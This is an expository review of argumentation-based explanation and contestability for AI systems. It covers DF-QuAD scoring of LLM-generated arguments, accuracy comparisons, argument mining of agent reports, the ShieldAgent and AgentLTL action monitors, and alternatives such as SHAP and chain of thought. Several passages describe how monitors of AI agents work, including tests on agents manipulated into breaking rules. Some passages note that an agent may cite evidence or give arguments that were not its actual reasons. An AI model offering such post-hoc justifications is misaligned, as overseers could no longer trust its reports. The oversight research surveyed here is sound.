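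The graph is a bipolar framework with a number attached to each argument. The calculation is called a gradual semantics because it gives each argument a degree of strength, whereas Dung's rules only accept or reject. The main experiments use one called DF-QuAD. It first combines an argument's attackers into a single number:

*A* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the attackers' strengths. Two attackers with strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 0.8, and *A* is 0 if there are no attackers. The supporters combine into *S* in the same way. An argument with base score *b* then has a strength of

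- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is at least as large as *S*
- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is larger

The program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base scores, and works up to the claim.

Suppose somebody asks a language model whether the delivery robot may use the lift during a fire drill, and the model produces these arguments and scores:

| Argument | Role | Base score | Strength |
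|---|---|---|---|
| The robot may use the lift | claim | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The lift works normally in a drill | supports the claim | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| There is no real fire | supports "works normally" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Some buildings switch their lifts off | attacks "works normally" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nobody should use lifts in a drill | attacks the claim | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Drills should be realistic | supports "nobody should" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
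| That rule is for people, not robots | attacks "nobody should" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The argument that the lift works normally has an attacker at 0.60 and a supporter at 0.40, so its strength is 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.56. The argument that nobody should use lifts falls further, to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. The claim's final strength is therefore 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.58, and the answer is "true".

With only the first two arguments, the claim would have ended at 0.45 and the answer would have been "false". When a claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the answer depends only on which argument has the higher score.

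These strengths are not probabilities. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) says the same of the strengths it calculates for arguments about AI-generated metadata. With no attackers or supporters, an argument gets a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, and it gets 0.50 even if its base score is 0.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues adapted three question sets into true and false claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They tested seven language models on 500 claims from each set, half of them true.

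They compared four versions of the system with three baselines. The first baseline asks the model directly whether the claim is true, the second asks for its confidence from 0 to 100, and the third uses chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In two versions of the argumentative system the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, and in the other two it starts at the model's own estimate. Averaged over the seven models, the accuracies in percent are:

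| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Estimated confidence | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Arguments, neutral start, depth 1 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Arguments, neutral start, depth 2 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| Arguments, estimated start, depth 1 | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |
| Arguments, estimated start, depth 2 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 58.0 |

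Freedman and colleagues conclude that their system performs comparably with chain of thought, which is fair for the versions that start from the model's own estimate. But those versions stay within about a point of the estimated confidence baseline, which prompts the model for much the same number and uses no arguments. When the result depends on the arguments alone, accuracy is 3 to 6 points below that baseline. Most of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial estimate.

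One of their examples shows how much the guess can matter. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, these arguments would have raised the claim only to 0.575, so it must have started at about 0.7, and nothing in the graph explains that starting score.

More recent tests are less favourable. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. Asking the model directly gave 74.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for Freedman and colleagues' method at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2. Han and colleagues used the neutral start, which was the weaker choice in the original experiments.

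The paper's own method writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate and takes the claim's starting score from a second model designed to choose between given options. The method reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. Where the second model was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones. The arguments helped most when that model was unsure, which suggests using them only for doubtful cases.

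### What a user can change

A user who disagrees with a verdict can change a base score, or add or remove an argument. Suppose the building manager knows that this building switches its lifts off in drills. Raising that argument's base score from 0.60 to 1 lowers the strength of "the lift works normally" to 0.28. The claim's strength falls to 0.44, and the answer becomes "false".

In Freedman and colleagues' example, a user spots a fallacy in an argument against a claim and lowers the argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict on the claim from "false" to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive program with these controls that can also generate the graph from an uploaded document.

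Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim, or adding another such argument, cannot lower the claim's strength, and that the same changes on the opposing side cannot raise it. A change may still have no effect. For example, if one attacker already has a strength of 1, adding a second does not weaken the claim further.

The guarantee holds even when the user is wrong, so a manager who was thinking of a different building could overturn a correct verdict in the same way. In this system, only the user can check whether this building's lifts stop during drills. A verifier connected to the lift controller could check this automatically.

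### Training the scores

The arguments might work better if the model were trained to score them. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a scoring model on claims with known answers, adjusting its scores to bring each claim's final strength closer to the correct value. They can do this because DF-QuAD is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the final strength. The system answers "uncertain" when the strength is between 1/3 and 2/3.

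On 750 claims, the language model Qwen3-8B was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly and 58.5% when it wrote and scored arguments without training. A trained scorer raised the accuracy of the argumentative method to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of the best direct method, which was also trained. On a second set of real-world claims, with scores averaged so that each type of answer counted equally, the best argumentative version scored 47.1% and the best direct one 48.5%.

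After training, the base scores also tracked argument quality less closely. Freedman and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write sets of arguments in descending order of quality, then measured how well each scorer reproduced that order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained model scored 0.88 and the most accurate trained scorer scored 0.71. When they trained the same scorer to respect the order as well, agreement rose to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell to 58.4%.

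The order was a language model's judgment, so this does not prove that the accurate scorer rates arguments badly. But a user will naturally read a score of 0.9 as "this is a good argument", even though the training only rewards scores that lead to the right verdict.

### Arguments taken from documents

The arguments in both systems come from the model's existing knowledge. *ARGORA* (2026) has several models with different expert roles argue with each other, then averages three ratings of each argument, including one for evidence. A language model supplies all three ratings, so even the one for evidence is a subjective judgment.

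Arguments can also come from documents. Han and colleagues treat each retrieved passage as an argument. A model estimates how credible each passage is, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The program computes the grounded extension and passes it, along with all the passages and their credibility scores, to a language model that writes the final answer.

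In one case, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. The headline of a report says it did, but the body says he tore it by vomiting. The body defeats the headline because its credibility score is higher (0.62 against 0.40). With this information, the model correctly answers "no". It had answered "yes" when given only the passages.

Conflicts like this were rare. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses the graph only when it rejects at least one passage. The filter improved on ordinary retrieval in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. They added it after examining results on the same datasets, so the gains need confirming on new ones. The final model can also ignore the grounded extension, so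 the graph may not explain its answer.

ArgEval, the system presented in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026), comes closer to using verifiers. It reads clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and builds a general graph of arguments for and against each treatment. Each argument has a formal condition for when it applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves an important functional area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of general fitness.

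For each patient, a language model reads the case description and fills in values such as age and fitness. A program then checks every condition, removes the arguments that do not apply, and scores the rest with DF-QuAD. Because all patients share the same general graphs, a doctor who corrects an argument for one patient also corrects it for later patients.

Dejl and colleagues tested 16 versions on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The best version matched an oncologist's rules 88.2% of the time and the worst did so 44.3% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the same language model without arguments. The measure is lenient, since it counts scores from 0.5 to 1 as matching "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 as "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 as "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system could match every label by giving every treatment 0.5. In half of the versions,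 a treatment keeps that score when none of its arguments applies. The best version also ranked the treatments slightly better than the model alone, so its result is probably not due only to the lenient measure.

The program checks the conditions exactly, but a language model extracts the values from a text and may misread them. A hospital could avoid this risk for some values by taking them directly from test results.

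### Turning agents' reports into a graph

The systems above use arguments to reach an answer. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) instead turn text that agents have already written into a graph. They argue that we should judge AI systems by the arguments they can give, as we do with people, whose thinking we also cannot observe.

Their pipeline works in stages:

1. A version of GPT-4.1-mini that they trained for the task goes through the text section by section and picks out each claim or premise.
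2. A smaller language model, ModernBERT, looks at pairs of these statements and decides whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither.
3. The pipeline builds a bipolar version of an assumption-based framework from the results.
4. A solver searches for the largest admissible sets of statements.

A user can add facts in a separate file. The pipeline extracts them in the same way, but allows connections only from facts to the agents' statements, so a fact can support or attack any statement but cannot be attacked itself. This makes checking quick, because the program only has to list the statements that a fact attacks. It can then send those statements back to the agents with a request to address the problem.

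As with the box-moving robot's evidence, the agents cannot dispute these facts, even though they are only what the user wrote. If the file contains an old passenger limit for the lift, that limit will attack a correct statement about the new one, and the agents cannot challenge it.

### What the extraction scores measure

Cakar and Kristensson tested a program that labels each word in a collection of student essays as beginning, continuing or ending an argumentative statement, or as lying outside one. They report a macro F1 score of 94.44. An F1 score combines precision, the share of a program's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that it finds, and a macro score is the average across the categories. When Cakar and Kristensson counted only statements with exactly the right boundaries, the score was 86.97.

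The second result, 0.81, is for deciding how two statements are related, tested on a collection of about 290 short texts. The test supplied the statements with their correct boundaries, so the score does not reflect mistakes from the first stage. A trained version of GPT-4.1 achieved this score, but the pipeline uses ModernBERT, which scored 0.79 at a much lower cost.

For fact-checking, the detailed results matter more than the average. ModernBERT found only about 70% of the attacks, so even with perfect extraction it could miss three contradictions in ten. It also labelled about 19% of the unrelated pairs as related. A long report with a hundred statements has 9,900 ordered pairs. If 200 of those were related, the same error rate would produce about 1,800 false connections among the rest. The pipeline can reduce that number by comparing only statements from nearby sections.

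Both scores measure how well the pipeline recovers the arguments in a text, so a perfect score would mean the graph contained every argument the agents made, including bad ones.

### The risk-assessment demonstration

Cakar and Kristensson tried the pipeline on a risk assessment written by a team of language model agents. One pair of agents recruits the team, typically five to eight experts on different subjects. A coordinator then leads them through the Structured What-If Technique, an established method for finding risks by asking what could go wrong. Each expert consists of one agent that proposes ideas, another that criticises them and a third that writes up the result.

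The resulting graph had only one attack for every twelve supports. The researchers suspected that the type of document was the reason, so they ran the pipeline on a 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, where the ratio was one to four. This suggests that the pipeline can recognise disagreement when there is more of it.

To test the fact-checking, they chose statements from the risk assessment by hand and planted facts that contradicted them. The pipeline found attacks from the planted facts, and the rate of attacks roughly tripled. But they do not report how many contradictions the pipeline missed or how many of the new attacks were false, and false attacks would also have raised the rate.

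The paper has "trust in agents" in its subtitle, but it reports no test of whether people trusted the assessments more or were better at telling good ones from bad. The demonstration shows that people can inspect a long report as a graph and that the graph can expose some contradictions with known facts. Where no known fact applies, the pipeline checks the agents' statements only against each other, and they can support each other even if they are all false.

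The comparison with people works best for documents like this one. If an agent warns that a pump could overheat, an engineer can check the pump without knowing how the agent arrived at the warning. But if the agent has switched the pump off and somebody asks why, a good argument for doing so may not be the agent's actual reason.

### Checking actions against rules instead

A system can also check an agent's next action without using arguments. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a language model agent that supervises other agents as they use websites. The supervising agent reads policy documents, extracts rules and breaks each one into predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. A rule about deleting data might contain the predicates "the agent is deleting data" and "the user has confirmed".

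Before the agent it supervises takes an action, ShieldAgent finds the rules for that type of action. It fills in the rules' predicates using the agent's history, the current web page and tools, then runs code to check which rules the action would break. Each rule has a learned weight. ShieldAgent adds up the weights of the rules that would hold if the agent acted and, separately, those of the rules that would hold if it did not. It converts the two totals into probabilities and blocks the action if the probability for acting is too far below the probability for not acting.

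Suppose the agent is about to delete data without confirmation, and the only relevant rule has a weight of 2. Not acting satisfies the rule and acting breaks it, so not acting has a probability of about 0.88 and acting about 0.12, a gap of 0.76. An action that broke only a minor rule, with a weight of 0.2, would have a gap of 0.10. A designer who tolerated gaps of up to 0.2 would block the first action and allow the second.

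The predicates serve the same purpose as verifiers, but the rules do not attack each other. ShieldAgent's explanation therefore lists the rules that an action breaks, without the chain of exceptions that the taxi's supervisor could report. An exception must be written into a rule from the start or handled by another rule that outweighs the first. This approach is simpler, and probably enough when the policy already specifies how its rules interact.

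Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 records of web agents, including many agents they had manipulated into breaking rules. ShieldAgent classified 90.4% of the records correctly when the attack targeted the agent and 91.7% when it targeted the website. The best of the three alternatives reached 82.0% and 84.8%. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe behaviour.

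Supervising an agent while it worked was harder. Among the tasks an agent completed on GitLab, a site for managing code, the share that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. Some of ShieldAgent's predicates are also inferred rather than observed directly. Its tools include searches of the recorded history and trained models that answer yes-or-no questions about it. These models can make the same kinds of mistake as the lift robot's crowd detector.

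*AgentLTL* (2026) checks rules about the order of events against a record of the agent's tool calls. The record contains each call's tool name, inputs, result and position in the sequence. For example, if a rule requires the agent to look up an account before changing it, the record shows whether the lookup came first, so no model has to judge whether the agent followed the rule.

### Arguments tied to tool outputs and logs

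Some recent systems require agents to argue from this kind of record. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes agents that investigate security alerts. A Strategist agent plans the investigation, and an Executor agent runs the tools and enters their results in a ledger without interpreting them. The Strategist then proposes that the alert is real or a false alarm, and must cite the ledger entries that support this. Another agent challenges the proposal, and a Judge either gives a verdict or sends the case back for more evidence.

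If the Strategist calls an alert a false alarm because the login came from an office computer, an analyst can open the cited entry and see which computer it was. The conclusion may still be wrong, since a thief could have been using that computer. After confirming where the login came from, the analyst can separately question whether that makes the alert a false alarm.

Evidence that tools improve such debates comes mainly from systems without formal argument graphs. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), each debating agent has a different external tool for checking facts, and the system improved on earlier debate systems by up to 35%. *DART* (2025) uses disagreements between agents that interpret images to decide which specialist tools to call. On medical images it did 1.3% better than the strongest single agent, while an ordinary debate did 2.7% worse. These results measure how accurate the answers are,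 not whether the arguments explain them.

An accurate citation to a log doesn't show whether the cited entry influenced the agent's decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence through an agent's work, distinguishes what happened, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. The Strategist might decide that an alert is a false alarm because most alerts are, then search the ledger for an entry that supports that conclusion. Rerunning the investigation without the office login would help show whether that entry affected the decision.

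## Comparison with other explanation methods

Several other methods of explaining AI decisions also change an input and rerun the system, but they don't use arguments. Others summarise an agent's behaviour, report its stored goals or examine the network inside it.

Suppose the delivery robot enters a crowded lift while people are getting out. Argumentation explains this decision with {*a*, *c*}, meaning that the robot may enter because the people crowding the lift are leaving. Now suppose a trained network makes the same decisions without any arguments. It takes in the robot's readings and gives a score of 1 for entering or 0 for waiting, with 0 only if the lift is crowded and nobody is getting out.

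### Feature attribution

LIME makes many altered copies of the current situation, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each input's score is its weight in the formula. If the four combinations of "crowded" and "getting out" count equally, crowding scores −0.5 and people getting out scores +0.5. The parcel's colour scores 0.

LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the real situation. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, the scores become −0.33 and +0.67, even though the network hasn't changed. The formula is also only an approximation, and with equal weights its result differs from the network's score by 0.25 in all four situations. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure the faithfulness of such a formula by its average squared error, which here is 0.0625.

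SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. It starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. For example, the baseline might be an empty lift with a score of 1. If crowding comes first, the score drops to 0, and people getting out then brings it back to 1. In the opposite order, neither input changes the score. The averages are −0.5 for crowding and +0.5 for people getting out.

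Both methods identify which inputs pushed the decision, and in which direction. They need no hand-written rules, only the ability to run the network on altered inputs. But they don't show how the two reasons are related. A second robot would have the same SHAP scores as the first if it subtracted half a point for a crowd and added half a point for people getting out, whether or not there was a crowd. In an argument graph, the first robot's *c* would attack *b*, while the second robot's *c* would support *a* directly.

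The scores are also easy to misread. The robot here would enter the lift whether or not it was crowded, but a score of −0.5 for crowding seems to mean that it would be more willing to enter an emptier one. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) warns that a positive SHAP score does not necessarily mean that increasing the input would increase the prediction. In its study, crowdworkers given SHAP scores generally did no better than chance on such questions, and neither did those given no explanation. Some of those given LIME scores did well, but results in that group varied more.

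### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. A program finds it by altering the inputs and rerunning the network. In the lift example, the robot would have waited if nobody had been getting out, but removing the crowd would not have changed the decision.

This identifies the same fact as *c* but leaves out the objection that made it matter. It also handles redundant reasons. If people getting out and an out-of-date passenger count were each enough for the robot to enter, no single change reverses the decision, so the search tries changing both.

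When the robot waits outside a crowded lift, either of two equally small changes would have led it to enter. The lift could have been emptier, or people could have been getting out. Knowing this helps a passenger who wants to let the robot in, but it doesn't explain why a crowd should count against entering.

The designer has to supply a measure of distance to determine, for example, whether one passenger fewer is a bigger change than ten per cent more battery. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most programs search heuristically, so they find a close alternative but not always the closest. The search could also return an impossible situation, such as people getting out of an empty lift, unless the designer rules it out.

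### Summaries of a learned policy

If the robot learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, a summary can show what it generally does. One method selects the states where the choice of action matters most, by subtracting the expected reward of the worst action from that of the best. At a packed lift, the expected reward might be 5 for waiting and −20 for driving in, a difference of 25. In an empty corridor, it might be 6 for driving on and 5 for pausing, a difference of 1. The summary would show a clip of the robot waiting at the lift and leave out the corridor.

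Another method is to train a small decision tree to imitate the policy. Suppose that in 2% of the robot's encounters, the lift is crowded with people getting out. A tree with the single rule "wait if the lift is crowded" would agree with the network 98% of the time but be wrong about the decision we want explained.

A summary helps a building manager decide whether to buy the robot, but it is much less helpful to the person in the corridor, who asked about one decision.

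### Logs of beliefs and goals

An agent that stores its beliefs, goals and preferences can report which of them led to an action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses a goal-plan tree, which breaks each goal into alternative plans and each plan into steps, with conditions attached. In its example, an agent that wants coffee can go to the kitchen with a staff card, use a machine in Ann's office if she is there, or pay at a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card.

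Asked why it fetched its own card, the agent gives six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, it gives only two, that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The contrast removes the other four because they led the agent to the kitchen and apply equally to both cards.

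The lift robot could report that it was delivering a parcel upstairs, believed that people were getting out, and preferred the lift to the ramp. This explanation is faithful if the robot bases its choices on its stored beliefs and preferences, but someone has to write the goals and plans, much as they would the arguments in an argumentation framework.

Conflicts are harder to see in a plan's log than in an argument graph. For example, a plan might have the condition "the lift is not crowded, or people are getting out". The log would show that the condition was met, but a reader would have to work out that people getting out answers the objection that the lift is crowded.

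### Chain of thought

A robot controlled by a language model might write, "The lift is full, but two people are stepping out, so I can go in," and then enter. Anybody can read this explanation, and it needs no hand-written arguments. The model generates the reasoning first and uses it as part of the input for generating the action, so the action can depend on the reasoning but isn't guaranteed to.

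An engineer can test this by changing the sentence to "nobody is stepping out" and letting the model continue. If the robot still enters, that sentence probably did not matter. The engineer can also change something the text never mentions, such as the colour of the doors, and see whether the action changes. These tests cannot cover every possible influence.

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a language model explaining a robot's decision afterwards may make up an answer if it doesn't have the robot's execution logs. For example, it could easily write that a robot entered a crowded lift because people were getting out, even if nobody moved.

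### Analysis of the network itself

Researchers can also look for the parts of the network that represent the crowd. They record the network's activations on many images and train a simple classifier to predict from them whether people are getting out. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

To test whether certain activations affect a detector's decision, researchers can copy them from a run on an image where nobody is leaving into a run on an image where people are. If the score falls from 1 to 0, those activations affected the decision. This test could expose a detector that relied on bright corridor lights.

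Analysing the network's internals is potentially the most faithful method, because it examines the process that produced the decision. It also requires the most from the agent's owner, who has to provide access to the internals, and from the analysts, who have to find the relevant parts and check that no other route through the network has the same effect. A person who needs an explanation on the spot will not get one this way unless somebody has already done the analysis.

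### The methods side by side

| Method | Faithfulness | Hand-written knowledge | Conflicting reasons | Can a user challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation | reports the decision process if the graph decides; otherwise a hypothesis | usually a lot: arguments, attacks, verifiers | shows which objections failed and why | yes, by disputing a fact, argument or attack, if the designer allows it |
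| LIME and SHAP | approximate; varies with the settings | little | positive and negative scores | weakly |
| Counterfactuals | accurate about the altered case, silent about the process | little, apart from a distance measure | mostly hidden | weakly; better for showing what to change |
| Policy summary | good on average, possibly wrong about one case | little | mostly hidden | the general behaviour, but not one decision |
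| Log of beliefs and goals | reports the decision process if the agent decides from them | a lot: goals, plans, preferences | conditions and preferences | yes, by disputing a belief or preference |
| Chain of thought | unknown without tests | little | discussed in words | easily, but the reply may change nothing |
| Internal analysis | potentially high, if interventions confirm it | little, but much expert work | depends on what the analysts find | mainly by experts |

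Argumentation does best in the fourth column. Its main advantage over a good log is that it records defeated objections, which matters only when there were serious objections. A log is enough, for example, to explain why a robot with a flat battery stopped.

An argument graph omits a lift's weight limit if nobody wrote an argument about it, whereas feature attribution or a counterfactual search might reveal that a trained network responds to a parcel's weight.

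### What people find useful

Direct comparisons between argument-based explanations and other methods appear to be rare. In one, by Albini and colleagues, participants found argument-based explanations easier to understand than those from LIME and SHAP. Kori and colleagues compared their image debates with attribution methods using only automated measures, and Busy Barracks compared its hints only with a no-hint condition.

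Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, tested something that sounds closer to a direct comparison than it is. Eight physicians assessed explanations for ten real patients who had lost consciousness, each of whom had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. A statistical model made the diagnosis, and templates turned its features into three kinds of argument:

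- "Because" arguments gave two features that supported the diagnosis, chosen with LIME.
- Counterfactual arguments described what would have led to each of the other diagnoses.
- Exclusion arguments gave reasons for ruling out the other diagnoses.

All three kinds of explanation were worded as arguments, and none came from a graph of attacks, so the physicians' assessments cannot show whether argumentation is better or worse than LIME.

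The researchers had also edited the LIME-based arguments, replacing LIME's top two features with lower-ranked ones if the top two were not among those that medical experts considered relevant. A physician would therefore never see that the model had relied on something medically irrelevant, which is one of the main things an explanation should reveal.

Liedeker and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Grando and co-authors used an argumentation system to explain unusual responses to treatment. In certain situations, clinicians preferred fewer explanations and preferred text to graphs.

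For robots, there is better evidence about when people want an explanation. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 students and academics short scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher and expects it to go to the table. Instead, the robot opens the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door while holding things.

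Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the statistical model used the raw ratings, the probability of wanting an explanation was about 42% for people who were not at all surprised and 89% for those in the middle of the scale. The interval may be too narrow if the analysis treated the 120 responses from 33 people as independent.

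The participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness:

| Content of the explanation | Mean rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The same, plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| Specific action | 1.53 |

The low rating for goals makes sense because the user had given the robot its task and so already knew the goal. Key factors scored higher than a long list of beliefs, which supports selecting relevant reasons instead of reading out the log. Fan and Toni's definition is one way to select them. Wang and colleagues instead collect the conditions attached to the robot's current plan and to the plans above it.

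They also propose a simple way for the robot to decide when to explain itself. The robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it, so it does not explain the same behaviour again. The study's participants based these preferences on a picture and written descriptions, and none of them worked beside the robot.

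Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, cite two earlier studies with partly opposite results. In these studies, which had 30 and 38 participants, people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal. The researchers behind the larger study suggested that people may have preferred those explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

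An explanation can also do harm. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a human study in which people showed some preference for contrastive answers, and found some evidence that these raised trust and confidence in the system. But the study found no clear benefit from providing an explanation at all, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Higher trust is not necessarily good, since an explanation can make people trust a robot that is wrong.

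People may care more about other questions than about why a robot acted as it did. Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would want to ask a household robot. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned the details of what the robot had done, which can be looked up in a log. When participants rated how important it was to get an answer, why-questions had the second-lowest average of the 12 categories. Questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct had the highest averages.

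Most scenarios were video clips, largely from demonstrations of robots doing housework. Why-questions might matter more after a robot does something alarming, which would fit Wang and colleagues' result on surprise. An argument graph can also be used to answer many hypothetical questions, by setting a verifier to true or false and recomputing the extension. It can be used to answer "how do you know the lift is crowded?" only if somebody has added arguments about the detector.

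### Can an explanation overturn a decision?

Some explanations are meant to help people get a wrong decision reversed. Researchers call a system contestable if people can challenge its decisions effectively. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that a contestable system must explain itself, exchange arguments with the person challenging it, assess the grounds for the challenge, and revise its decision-making if the challenge succeeds. They consider computational argumentation ideally suited to these tasks.

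In one example, a bank's system counts applicants as continuously employed only if they have a job and have had no career breaks, and it refuses loans to everyone else. Feature attribution can show that a career break counted against an applicant. The rules also show that it did so because the system treats any career break as ending continuous employment. An applicant who took parental leave can then object that leave should not have this effect, and if the bank agrees, it can add an exception to the rule.

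According to Leofante and colleagues, people can contest an outcome without an explanation, but need one to contest the reasoning behind it or the model as a whole. Input–output explanations such as LIME and counterfactuals do not always give sufficient grounds for contesting the reasoning.

Freiesleben and two colleagues reach a similar conclusion about LIME and counterfactuals in a different way. Their paper won the Best Paper Award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), to which one of the three belongs, announced the award in *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026).

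Contestability differs from recourse. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what she could do to get a different one, such as pay off a debt. A counterfactual is a natural tool for this. If she instead contests a refusal because she believes it was wrong, she needs evidence that the model misjudged her.

Suppose LIME indicates that a loan applicant would improve her chances by asking for a larger loan. This seems absurd to her, so she concludes that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. Counterfactuals can at best show that a nearby decision is wrong, and the same is true of Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that nearly always keep the decision the same. Most models make errors somewhere, so this isn't enough to overturn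 the decision in her case.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can be enough:

- **Predictive multiplicity** means that equally well-supported models disagree about the person.
- **Incorrect feature values** are errors in the person's data that, once corrected, would change the decision.
- **Neglected overruling evidence** is information the model never considered that would change the decision.

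To see how the first works, suppose the bank trains ten models by the same procedure, and seven would refuse the applicant while three would accept her. Three of the models are wrong if refusal is the right decision given her data, and seven are wrong if acceptance is, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

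A 30% chance of error is a reason to look again, but on its own it seems a weak reason to reverse a decision. Proof that the bank recorded somebody else's debt is a much stronger reason. The third kind can also be strong, as when a student accused of cheating produces dated drafts of the essay.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence. They recommend letting people see their data, test the model with other values and submit new information.

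The result counts against some of argumentation's rivals, but it does not show that contestable AI needs argumentation. For example, an applicant who can prove that her income was recorded wrongly needs access to her data and a way to rerun the model. An argument graph could still help with corrected values, which change what a verifier returns, and with overruling evidence, which can enter as a new argument that attacks the old conclusion. Disagreement among equally good models has no obvious place in a single agent's graph.

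Freiesleben and colleagues also criticise Algocate, an earlier system by Henin and Le Métayer for contesting decisions, as difficult to use in practice because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. Hand-written argument graphs have a similar problem.

### Who should judge the challenge?

In the essay *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) agrees that contesting an AI decision is an argument, but holds that AI systems cannot and should not judge that argument themselves. In his idealised process, somebody learns of a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to challenge the decision and presents an argument. The system may then offer a justification, before someone settles the dispute.

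An explanation describes how a system reached its output, while a justification argues that the output is acceptable. A bank might explain a loan refusal by saying that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It might justify the refusal by arguing that the loan would violate its policy and leave the applicant with debt they couldn't afford. The applicant can dispute the figures or argue that a fair-lending norm should override the policy.

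Diakopoulos would therefore allow AI systems to present arguments. He disagrees with Leofante and colleagues that the machine should both assess the grounds of a challenge and respond to them.

Argumentation still requires someone to judge which arguments attack which. When the care robot's patient says that the decision to notify a nurse should be his, a program can add his argument to the graph and recompute the result. But someone must first decide whether his argument attacks the one about preventing harm or is attacked by it, and the two sides disagree about that. If the robot decided this using its existing priorities, it would reject the patient's argument because of the same rule he was challenging.

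If a passenger says that the lift was not crowded, a program can check another camera and recompute the decision. It seems reasonable to let software correct factual errors like this immediately, provided that people can appeal, but to leave disputes about priorities to somebody outside the system.

People who receive an explanation also need the power to act on it. Diakopoulos describes operators who deny responsibility, withhold information, blame human staff or delay. He cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's view that an operator who contests an output needs access to the reasons for it and the authority to act on them. Even a perfect argument graph doesn't help a patient if the nurse who reads it isn't allowed to overrule the robot.

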